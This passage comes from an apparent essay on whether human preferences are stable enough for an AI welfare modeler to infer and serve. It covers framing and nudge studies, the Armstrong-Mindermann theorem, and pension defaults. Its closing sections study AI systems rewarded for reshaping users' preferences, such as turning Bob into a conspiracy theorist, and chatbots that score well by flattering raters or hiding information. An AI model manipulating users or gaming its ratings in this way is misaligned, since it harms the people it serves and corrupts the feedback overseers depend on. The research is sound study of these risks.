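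Richard Klein and many colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They clearly found the effect again, but *d* fell from 1.13 in the original to about 0.6, which is still a large effect for rewording a sentence.

The two versions may differ in more than wording, though. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the version about lives describes a better program than the version about deaths, which implies that at least 400 will die. When Mandel wrote that exactly 200 people would be saved, the effect vanished. As in the dispute over anchors, part of what looks like an irrelevant feature changing people's preferences may be people sensibly inferring something the experimenter didn't intend. A modeler could address this by making sure people understood their options.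 This explanation works much better for numerical frames like this one than for choosing and pricing bets, where people read identical descriptions.

The evidence for nudges has held up less well. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 effect sizes from over 200 studies of choice architecture and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, which arises when studies that find nothing stay unpublished, and estimated an average of 0.04. They could not rule out an average effect of zero, but noted that the results varied so much that some nudges might still work well.

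To avoid missing unpublished studies, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, published or not, covering some 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people doing what the nudgers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos traced most of the gap to selective publication of small studies.

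These figures suggest that officials can't steer the public at will with a well-worded letter. But they measure behavior, and a letter can fail either because its readers know what they want or because nobody reads it. Few of the nudge units' trials tested defaults, which seem to affect behavior much more than letters and reminders do. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average *d* of 0.68, with wide variation. Even this doesn't show that defaults create preferences, since some people stay with a default because they have never thought about it.

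### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those who said afterward that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had picked a face they had turned down, sometimes citing features that only that face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

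A misleading number or an ambiguous sentence can't explain this result, but the faces may have been too alike for anyone to care which one they got. So the same group set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen. Shoppers missed at least half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, which taste quite different. In 2012 the group used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to moral questions, and 69% of respondents missed at least one of two reversals. Many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had written.

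These experiments are better evidence about how well people know their reasons than about whether they have preferences. A shopper can like one jam more, choose it for that reason, and then fail to check what is on the spoon because people rarely need to. But in a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose again between the same faces after a swap, and participants became more likely to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. Explaining a preference helped to produce one in these participants, so trying to learn what people want by asking them to explain themselves may change what they want.

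### Discovering a preference or settling into one

All these experiments may test people too early. Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice. In unfamiliar situations they respond impulsively. As they repeat a choice, live with the results and have something at stake, their behavior begins to reflect a stable preference. Later, they also learn to take other people's rational behavior into account. On this hypothesis, someone who has just received a mug, or just heard of two odd bets, hasn't yet found out what they want.

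The markets that ended preference reversals fit this moderately well, since they gave people repetition and feedback as well as penalties. Slovic reports that simpler measures had not been enough, such as putting the money on the desk in front of people or letting them trade the bets in an experimental market. Money seems to do little to stop reversals unless people also get practice and feedback.

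But the end of reversals shows only that people became consistent. Lichtenstein's student could have become consistent by changing either his price or his choice. Either change would have kept him from losing money on the mismatch in a market, so we can't tell from his later consistency whether he discovered which bet he valued more or just picked one and stuck to it.

A better test is whether people who start with different valuations reach the same one with practice, as they should if there is a preference to discover. They didn't in the experiments on sounds, where Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids within each group drew closer over nine rounds, so someone watching only one group would have thought that its members were discovering the right price. But people who had first considered a payment of 10 cents ended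 up earning 8 cents per sound on average, while those who had first considered $1 earned 59 cents.

In Amsterdam, trading also moved students' valuations, on average, toward those of whichever trading group they happened to be in. After two rounds of buying and selling wine, the average gap between a student's price and their group's starting average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. The students may have been learning from each other what the wine cost in the shops, or they may have been conforming.

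*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) examines how different kinds of practice affect the stability of preferences. In one study, 84 students compared unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the points they earned. The points determined most of the students' pay. Beforehand, some students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between two noises, either with one plainly better or with a real trade-off, such as a louder noise for more points. All of them then compared new noises in pairs. Preferences settled fastest among students who had faced the trade-offs. In further studies, making choices and repeating them also made preferences more stable.

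Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. In their example, a parent buying a first stroller can't decide whether heaviness means sturdiness or trouble, while an experienced parent who once owned a heavy stroller insists on a light one. This sensible compromise suits most everyday wants. But if the experienced parent had begun with a light stroller that tipped over, she might now insist just as firmly on a heavy one. In either case, a modeler would have good reason to respect her stable preference, but not to say that she had wanted that kind of stroller all along.

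### Growing up in East or West Germany

Institutions can shape what people want over decades, producing what are called endogenous preferences. Rewording a question would not reveal this influence. It is hard to study because people partly choose their institutions. A country may have generous welfare because its citizens already wanted it and voted for it.

*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, a 2007 paper by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used the division of Germany to test whether living under a political system changes what people want from the state. Germany had been one country until the end of the Second World War, and East Germans did not vote for the communist system they lived under until 1990. The paper used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private forces should be responsible for people's financial security in unemployment, illness and old age. East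 Germans favored the state more than West Germans did, even after accounting for the fact that they were poorer and stood to gain more from state support. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations to close. Preferences that one system had helped to form were gradually adjusting to another, though much more slowly than any change seen in the laboratory.

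The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment. In 2020 Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the two regions differed before the war in ways that might matter, including the size of the working class and support for left-wing parties. Millions of people also left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they probably liked communism less than those who stayed. These problems cast doubt on the size of communism's effect. They explain less well why the gap between East and West was wider among people who had lived longer under communism, and why it later shrank, though neither pattern is decisive on its own.

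If the effect is even partly real, a modeler would have trouble judging East Germany's welfare system by its citizens' wishes, because the same person would probably have rated it higher after growing up in Leipzig than in Hamburg. Both ratings could be sincere, well informed and stable across interviews.

### Which preferences look firm

People's rankings of similar things change least with context, especially when the differences are large. Hardly any of the business students valued the trackball above the keyboard, whatever their Social Security digits, and people who heard the scream reliably wanted more money to hear it for longer. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for a wine will turn it down at $200 under any framing researchers are likely to try. In choices like these, a modeler has a definite preference to predict and serve.

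Familiarity with a good reduces the effect of anchors but doesn't eliminate it. Ioannidis and colleagues found that anchors with some apparent meaning moved valuations of unfamiliar goods more than those of familiar ones such as wine and books. However, the undergraduates who drew cards were also pricing familiar things.

It is harder to tell whether people make up their basic values on the spot. The German surveys suggest that they don't make up their views about the state's duties this way, since answers invented during an interview would hardly depend on where someone had lived ten years earlier. But people given the trick questionnaire argued against moral opinions they had just written down. Both results could hold if people have a steady general outlook and only loose opinions on particular questions, but nobody has shown that this explains them.

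Preferences seem least stable when people put an exact price on something with no market, meet an option for the first time, or compare goods of very different kinds. Many of the decisions for which someone would most want a superintelligent adviser are like this. Nadia will probably choose between going abroad and moving home only once, so she can't settle her preference by making the choice repeatedly and learning from the results.

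An experiment could test how far practice helps with choices that people can repeat. Researchers would need a good that is new to everyone and has no known price, such as an unfamiliar food or a new kind of noise. Each person would roll dice to get a starting price, then spend several weeks making real trade-offs in private, so that nobody could copy anyone else. At the end, the researchers would measure how much each person valued the good, once by having them choose and once by having them name a price. If people with high and low rolls ended up with similar valuations, and the two methods agreed, Plott's hypothesis would have much stronger support. If each person became consistent but the dice rolls still predicted their valuations, practice would have settled their preferences without revealing any that existed before. The sample would have to be much larger than most in this field, since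 an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires about 780 people.

Researchers could run a similar test for values by giving the trick questionnaire to people who have already made sacrifices for their opinions. They could reverse the answers that long-standing vegetarians give about eating meat, or that conscientious objectors give about war. If these people also missed the change and defended the opposite view, it would be much harder to keep treating basic values as firm.

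## Whether perfect prediction would reveal a true preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behavior, however completely a modeler knows it, is compatible with every possible set of wants. Suppose that researchers had run every experiment they could think of on practice, framing and upbringing, and that a welfare modeler could predict the results for each person. The modeler could then predict what someone would choose, say and pay in any situation, including situations that will never arise, but those predictions alone would not reveal what the person wanted.

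Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique in which an AI system infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. Such systems usually assume that people make only random mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a system could infer without information about how well a person reasons.

### A planner and a reward

They describe a person by two components. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behavior, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If b is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the person when

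p(R) = b.

The moves of someone who loses a chess game could come from a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

The theorem generalizes this example. For any behavior b and any reward function R, some planner produces b from R, because a planner could ignore R and always produce b. The behavior therefore fits every reward function, including one on which the person wants only to be cold and hungry.

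The theorem already assumes that the modeler knows b and the person's environment perfectly, so neither better forecasting nor more watching would help. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how the person ranks options, and researchers can resolve some uncertainty about a perfect planner by observing it in many environments. But an imperfect planner may make different mistakes in each environment, so observing it in more of them may not help.

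The modeler could also do a lot of harm by guessing. Its regret is the gap between the reward it obtains and the most it could have obtained. Building on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the modeler does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior gives the modeler at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

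A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived. Scientists routinely reject contrived theories in favor of simpler ones that fit the same data, so perhaps a modeler could do this too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then point out three very simple pairs that fit any behavior:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
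|---|---|---|
| Produces b whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything the person does is a mistake |

A program for any of the three absurd pairs needs little more than a description of b. No other pair that fits b can be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward function produces b. The three are therefore among the simplest fitting pairs, at least in programming languages that can express basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them all out.

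A sensible pair would contain more information. For the students who priced chocolates and wine after writing down their social security digits, it would have to specify how far the digits distorted each price, while b specifies only the prices. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this extra information makes the sensible pair more complex.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a sensible pair of wants and biases takes much longer to describe than the behavior alone. Wants and biases produced the behavior, so the shortest description of it might itself consist of them, and the sensible pair would then add almost no length. But the shortest description might equally be about neurons, with no part that corresponds to wanting, and nobody knows which it is.

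The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Start with a sensible pair, p and R. Reverse the sign of every reward to get −R, and let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives before doing what p would do. The two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = b.

The new pair is only slightly longer than the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a father loves his children and sometimes neglects them by mistake, or hates them and usually looks after them by mistake.

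A physicist can also reverse two signs in a theory without changing its predictions, but this doesn't undermine physics because the physicist loses nothing by it. The reversal matters when modeling a person, because a modeler that adopted −R would predict the father perfectly and then try to separate him from his children.

Nobody would believe the second story about the father. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people reject it because they make normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

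The second pair in the table arises in practice when researchers fit models to real choices. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 80% of days and drives on the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an analyst can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability, which here gives −0.22 for the bus and −1.61 for the car. These rewards fit her behavior perfectly, but they only restate it and may wrongly predict what she would do if parking became cheaper.

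*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior in a single environment doesn't determine a person's reward function without further assumptions, even if the person plans expertly. Experiments that change the environment can narrow down the possible reward functions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work showing that some predictions about behavior and welfare are the same whichever of the remaining reward functions is correct. But the analyst still has to assume something about how people plan.

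### One worker, three explanations

In everyday cases, the competing explanations are all plausible. Omar has started a job with a pension plan, and he keeps whatever contribution rate his employer makes the default, from 0% to 15% of his pay. Here are three possible reasons:

| Explanation | What Omar wants | How he plans |
|---|---|---|
| Real switching costs | A good pension, and to avoid paperwork that he finds miserable | Well |
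| Inattention | A good pension | He never considers changing the rate |
| Anchoring | A good pension | He starts from the default and fails to adjust away from it |

All three predict that he will contribute nothing if the default is 0% and 6% if the default is 6%. (Anchoring makes a different prediction about workers who do switch, since it implies that they will choose rates close to the default.)

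Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, turn the first two explanations into a single formula. Let u(x) be the value to Omar of contributing at rate x, d the default, and x\* the rate that would be best for him. He switches only if

u(x\*) − u(d) > γ.

Here γ is the as-if cost, meaning that he behaves as if switching would cost him that much. If he does switch, his actual welfare is

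u(x\*) − πγ,

where π is the share of the as-if cost that is real, from 0 to 1. If the paperwork really is as miserable as his behavior suggests, π is 1. If he simply never thinks about his pension, π is 0. If he dreads the paperwork more than it deserves, π is somewhere in between.

Suppose the default rate is 0%, a 6% rate is worth $900 more to Omar, and he would switch only for a gain of more than $2,000. If his employer makes him choose a rate, his welfare changes by 900 − 2,000π dollars, where π is the share of the as-if cost that is real. He gains $900 if none of that cost is real, loses $1,100 if all of it is, and breaks even when π is 0.45.

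The condition that predicts whether Omar switches doesn't contain π. A modeler could therefore know u and γ to the cent, and predict whether he would switch from any default, without knowing whether making him choose would help or hurt him. Goldin and Reck call this normative ambiguity, or uncertainty about whether an observed effect reflects a real preference or a mistake. In *Rationalizations and Mistakes* (2018), they find the same problem with people who stay in an old health plan or don't claim benefits they are entitled to.

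A perfect modeler would know more about Omar than his pension choices. If it predicted that he would switch as soon as he got a text message about his pension, avoiding the paperwork could hardly be worth $2,000 to him. In health insurance studies that Goldin and Reck describe, the apparent cost of switching plans fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once researchers allowed for inattention. But this doesn't settle how much of the remaining cost is real, or whether having to think about the choice is itself a burden. Omar may avoid thinking about his pension because thinking about old age upsets him.

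When people choose an option because they were required to decide, this does not by itself show that they had wanted it all along and that only a mistake had stopped them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues found in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009) that enrollment in a pension plan was 28 percentage points higher when a company required new employees to decide than when they had to sign up themselves. But an employee who has to fill in the form anyway saves no effort by staying out, so enrollment would rise whether the effort of signing up was real or imagined.

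### Which default is best

Many American employers offer a pension plan called a 401(k) and match their employees' contributions up to a limit. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2011, revised 2015), Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov fitted several theories of default effects to contribution data. They then worked out the best default under each theory, using the unambiguous choice relation to see how far workers' conflicting choices left that default undetermined.

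If workers procrastinate or don't pay attention, the best default contribution rate is usually the highest rate that the employer matches. Many workers want that rate, so few have to switch. This result barely depends on how much of the apparent switching cost is real, in part because the workers who do switch tend to have low costs. With a generous match, a default of zero can cost workers 2% or more of their earnings.

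If workers anchor on the default, their choices conflict so much that the analysis reveals little about what is good for them. Bernheim and colleagues then tried judging welfare from a neutral frame, in which no anchor affects the choice. Judged this way, workers do about equally well under any default. Since higher contributions cost employers and the government money, the best default is zero.

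Almost any default could be best under some combination of theory and way of judging welfare, though the matched rate and zero had the strongest support. The data seemed to favor anchoring, the theory that leaves the most room for disagreement about welfare. Goldin and Reck caution that anchoring fits better partly because it gives the model an extra number to adjust. Even if anchoring is the right explanation, someone still has to assume that choices made without an anchor reflect what a worker really wants.

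Goldin and Reck studied a firm that added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay. An employee on the median salary of $40,000 behaved, on average, as if switching from the default cost $2,028, or more than 100 hours' pay. If the employer could only choose a default between 0% and 15%, 6% was best for any value of π.

Once they let the employer require everyone to choose, the answer depended on π. They measured each policy against an ideal in which every employee got their favorite rate without any cost:

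| Policy | Average loss if none of the as-if cost is real | Average loss if all of it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 6% | About $160 | About $200 |
| Required choice | $0 | About $1,760 |

Requiring a choice is better if the real share of the as-if cost is less than 8%, or about $162 for the average employee. Above that threshold, a 6% default is better, and it also minimizes the number of people who switch. More generally, Goldin and Reck prove that requiring a choice can be either the best policy or the worst, depending on π.

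They think the real cost is probably below the threshold. At $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay, and the form takes less than an hour. Employees also have to think about which rate they want, but even if the whole process took two hours, they would have to value that time at about $80 an hour for the cost to reach $162. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that an hour of worrying about retirement is no worse than several hours at work.

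Required choice is also much riskier than the 6% default. A planner who thought every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect required choice to cost employees 2.3% of their earnings on average, compared with 0.4% for the default.

Required choice looks worse still if employees save too little even when they choose carefully. In Goldin and Reck's model, average undersaving of about 7% is enough to make required choice inferior whatever the value of π. Economists disagree about how common undersaving is. Some estimate that fewer than half of people save the right amount for retirement, and others that more than 80% do.

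Even the size of the as-if cost depends on a theory. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) explains similar inertia with a switching cost of only about $250. Earlier estimates ran into thousands of dollars because, according to the paper, they didn't allow for workers who contribute nothing now and make up for it by contributing more later. If Omar plans to do this, keeping a default of 0% costs him much less than it seems. A modeler that could predict his future saving could check this, but it would still have to decide how much of the $250 was a real cost.

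Planners may sometimes need only a rough estimate of people's bias. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) studies cases in which switching costs are small and people's favorite rates vary smoothly. It finds that minimizing the number of people who switch is approximately best unless people give the benefits of switching less than a third of their proper weight, in which case the opposite policy is best. A planner who was confident that the bias was milder than this would not have to measure it exactly. When many people want the same rate, minimizing switching remains approximately best even if the bias is large.

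### Learning what people count as a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. For example, they would agree that someone who walked into a glass door did so by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and because their theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share some normative assumptions. A modeler could learn those assumptions from people and use them to interpret behavior.

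*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach. It accepts that behavior alone is not enough and proposes training a system on tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it. The system learns how people's behavior relates to what they want in those tasks, then applies this to new tasks.

The approach seems promising for games, where researchers can safely assume that nearly everyone is trying to win, and for other tasks in which people make similar mistakes. It is harder to apply to Omar, because to label his case researchers would first have to decide whether his dislike of paperwork was part of what he wanted or an obstacle to it.

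People's judgments also conflict in some of the cases where a modeler most needs them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers to the Allais paradox were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

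Researchers could find out how widely people agree by describing workers like Omar to people in several countries, varying the wording and order, and asking whether having to choose would be good for such workers. If most people gave the same answer, a modeler would have an assumption that the people it served could accept, though their agreement wouldn't prove it true. If they disagreed, the modeler's designers would have to pick an assumption and defend it.

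### Asking the person and looking inside the brain

The obvious way to find out why Omar keeps the default is to ask him. The theorem covers his answer too, because speaking is behavior, and some planner would make him say the opposite of what he wants. This isn't a serious worry in practice, because we need only the modest normative assumption that people are usually sincere and know something about their own minds.

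People's words and actions often conflict. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey at a large American company in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and only 3% did so. Perhaps most of them wanted to save more and never got around to it. Or perhaps they gave the answer that sounds responsible, and their inaction showed what mattered more to them.

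Goldin and Reck suggest looking for other evidence, such as how much people would pay to avoid similar paperwork or how they feel after completing it. People may also misjudge how burdensome other paperwork would be, and questions about feelings may miss something that matters. But if Omar would pay only $15 to skip a similar form, and felt fine after choosing a pension rate, the claim that choosing was as bad for him as losing $2,000 would be hard to defend.

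Experiments can also separate the possible causes. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points. Further experiments suggested that the main causes were a bias toward the present and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save. Presumably at least part of that effort is a real burden. For the bias toward the present, someone has to decide whether a person's reluctance now should count for more than their regret later.

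Brain data might reveal wants that behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet, and two opposite wants could explain why. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is so strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and expect that he will because he seems so confident.

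Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which explanation is right. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below 50%. But the observer would have to work out which activity in her brain represents her chance of winning, because it isn't labeled. In practice, it would also help to see what she did when she knew Bob's cards.

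In the same way, a scan might show that changing his pension rate had never crossed Omar's mind, which would be strong evidence that he wasn't avoiding paperwork. Bernheim and colleagues think that evidence about how people make decisions could give objective reasons to trust choices made in one frame over those made in another. Goldin and Reck reply that such evidence can't do this without an outside judgment about how choices reveal preferences.

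Goldin and Reck are right that someone has to supply such a judgment, but sometimes hardly anybody would dispute it. If Omar didn't know he could change his rate, few people would say he preferred the default. People would be more likely to disagree about whether he did if he knew but found the subject too unpleasant to think about.

### Whether there is a fact to find

The theorem is about what a modeler can infer from behavior, so it doesn't rule out facts that behavior can't reveal. Nobody will ever find out what a particular Roman soldier ate on the morning of a battle, but there is still a fact about it. There may likewise be a fact about what share of Omar's apparent switching cost is real.

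We know what would make a claim about the soldier's breakfast true, but it is less clear what would make it true that exactly 30% of Omar's reluctance reflects a real burden. It might depend on how unpleasant he would find the paperwork, or on whether he would be glad afterward that he had done it. Both questions could have definite answers, and those answers might conflict. A modeler that predicted both would still need a reason to use one of them as the measure of Omar's welfare.

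The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat people and some machines as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what they will do. According to the blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we work out someone's preferences for a different purpose, which is to satisfy them. If so, predicting Omar's behavior successfully doesn't show that a modeler has described his preferences correctly.

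Brain evidence could bear on whether there is a true preference. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that people use the same stored valuation to price a bet and to choose whether to play it, and that the two methods merely distort it in different ways. That would support the idea that people have values but report them imperfectly. If people instead built a valuation from different inputs for each method, with no common valuation behind them, it would be much more plausible that they create such preferences by answering.

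### Acting without knowing

A planner can't always wait for this evidence. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, assume that each person has a true preference, which their choices reveal in some frame, but that the planner doesn't know which frame. The planner could assign each frame a probability of being the right one. If that seems too speculative, the planner could consider a range of plausible probabilities and choose the policy with the least bad worst case.

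A risk-averse planner will then avoid policies that are excellent under some frames and terrible under others. Naik and Reck find that extreme defaults, which push people to choose for themselves, are not robust in this sense. At the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, a planner who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose the 6% default, even if she thought required choice was probably a little better.

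This is sensible advice for pensions, where one policy can't go very wrong. It is harder to apply to Mary, who prefers whichever health plan is the default. A planner would have to compare her loss from having Bronze if she truly prefers Gold with her loss from having Gold if she truly prefers Bronze. Naik and Reck liken this to comparing the welfare of two different people, and don't claim to have solved the problem.

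They also respond to the objection that people construct preferences as they choose, which they concede threatens anyone who claims to know a person's true preference. They think it is still useful to assume that a true preference exists but may be unknowable, because this shows where disagreements about welfare come from. But if Mary has no true preference between Bronze and Gold, the planner's probabilities are decisions about how much each frame should count, not chances of being right, and predicting her more accurately would not improve them. A modeler that believed she had a true preference would have reason to delay a decision to look for better evidence of it. If she has none, there is no such evidence to wait for, and Mary or someone else has to decide which plan she gets.

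## Whether a person's preferences can be served without being shaped

Whoever decides which health plan Mary gets also decides what she will come to want, because she ends up preferring whichever plan she has. Letting her choose doesn't remove this influence, since someone still has to describe the plans and put one of them first. A welfare modeler that predicts people in order to help them also shapes what they want. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that people adapt to an AI system once it is in use, so they come to differ from the people its designers trained it to predict.

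Some influence is therefore unavoidable, as the cafeteria example suggested, but an incentive to influence people is a different problem. An assistant that lists restaurants alphabetically will give some users a taste for whatever comes first, but it isn't rewarded for doing so. Suppose developers instead train it to maximize how pleased its users are over the next year, and people who like burgers are easier to please than people who like trying new things. Turning adventurous eaters into burger eaters would then raise its score. Training favors whatever behavior scores well, so the assistant could learn to do this without intending to.

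### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A formal model of this incentive comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI developers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In this model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes an action at step t, it may change both the world, s, and the person:

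(sₜ, θₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁).

The AI's actions can therefore change how the person judges those actions. Two versions of the same person may give the same action different rewards, so the AI has no definite total reward to maximize until someone decides which version should judge each step.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that the person's cognitive state could take, compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition is broader than the everyday idea of an incentive, because it covers an AI that developers reward only for acting at random, if random actions happen to change people. An "incentive" in this sense doesn't have to involve anything like a motive, which seems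 reasonable for a safety test because the person changes either way.

Their main example is Bob, who despises conspiracy theories. An AI system can leave him alone or show him some, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. These are the rewards that each version of Bob gives to each action:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
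|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes satisfaction as Bob feels it at each moment. If it leaves him alone for H steps, it gets 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, while he still hates them, and gains 100 at each later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Leaving Bob alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0. Influencing him is better over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore make Bob into someone he would now hate to be.

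The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one. If the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be before, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. The AI incurs the penalty for changing the person once and gets the benefit at every step afterward. This is worrying for a modeler meant to look after someone's whole life, because its horizon would be decades long.

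To weigh Bob's earlier preferences against his later ones, a modeler has to compare feelings across two states of mind, which is much like comparing the welfare of two people. Someone who thinks satisfaction at each moment is the right goal might say that the table gets Bob wrong. If he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first step at −100,000, and the AI would leave him alone for much longer. But the later Bob could then rate conspiracy theories at a million, and each could keep making his ratings more extreme in response to the other. The modeler could ignore the ratings and measure how strongly each Bob feels, but would still have to compare the two.

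### Judging by what someone wanted at first

The obvious fix is to judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. The AI would then leave him alone, because nothing he would enjoy as a conspiracy theorist would count.

If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the AI, however, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he came to doubt them on his own, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking people again every few months what they want may not help, because someone who is locked in may renew the old instructions.

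Serving initial preferences can also destroy them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each step of that life at −10. If the assistant goes by his initial preferences, it should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

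### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's preferences change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person judges what the AI does:

| Objective | Who judges each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | The AI converts Bob, because the later Bob enjoys the result |
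| Final reward | The person as they end up | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The AI locks people in, and makes the would-be poet miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and still pushes the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
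| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still gain from influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction is allowed |

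Several of these objectives resemble what developers already do. A recommender system that learns from clicks over a long period roughly maximizes real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to rate answers they have just read, which is closer to final reward. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, because it gives authority to people's extrapolated wishes.

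Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (for "unambiguous desirability"), is the most cautious. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, with versions of a person in place of frames.

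For Bob, the rule allows only inaction. His present self rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, so he vetoes any policy that shows him even one. The conspiracy theorist he could become would rate being left alone at −100, but he can't veto it, because the rule doesn't require anyone to approve of inaction. The constrained objective is also strict, because almost any useful action changes what someone will want later. Even recommending a good novel might violate it.

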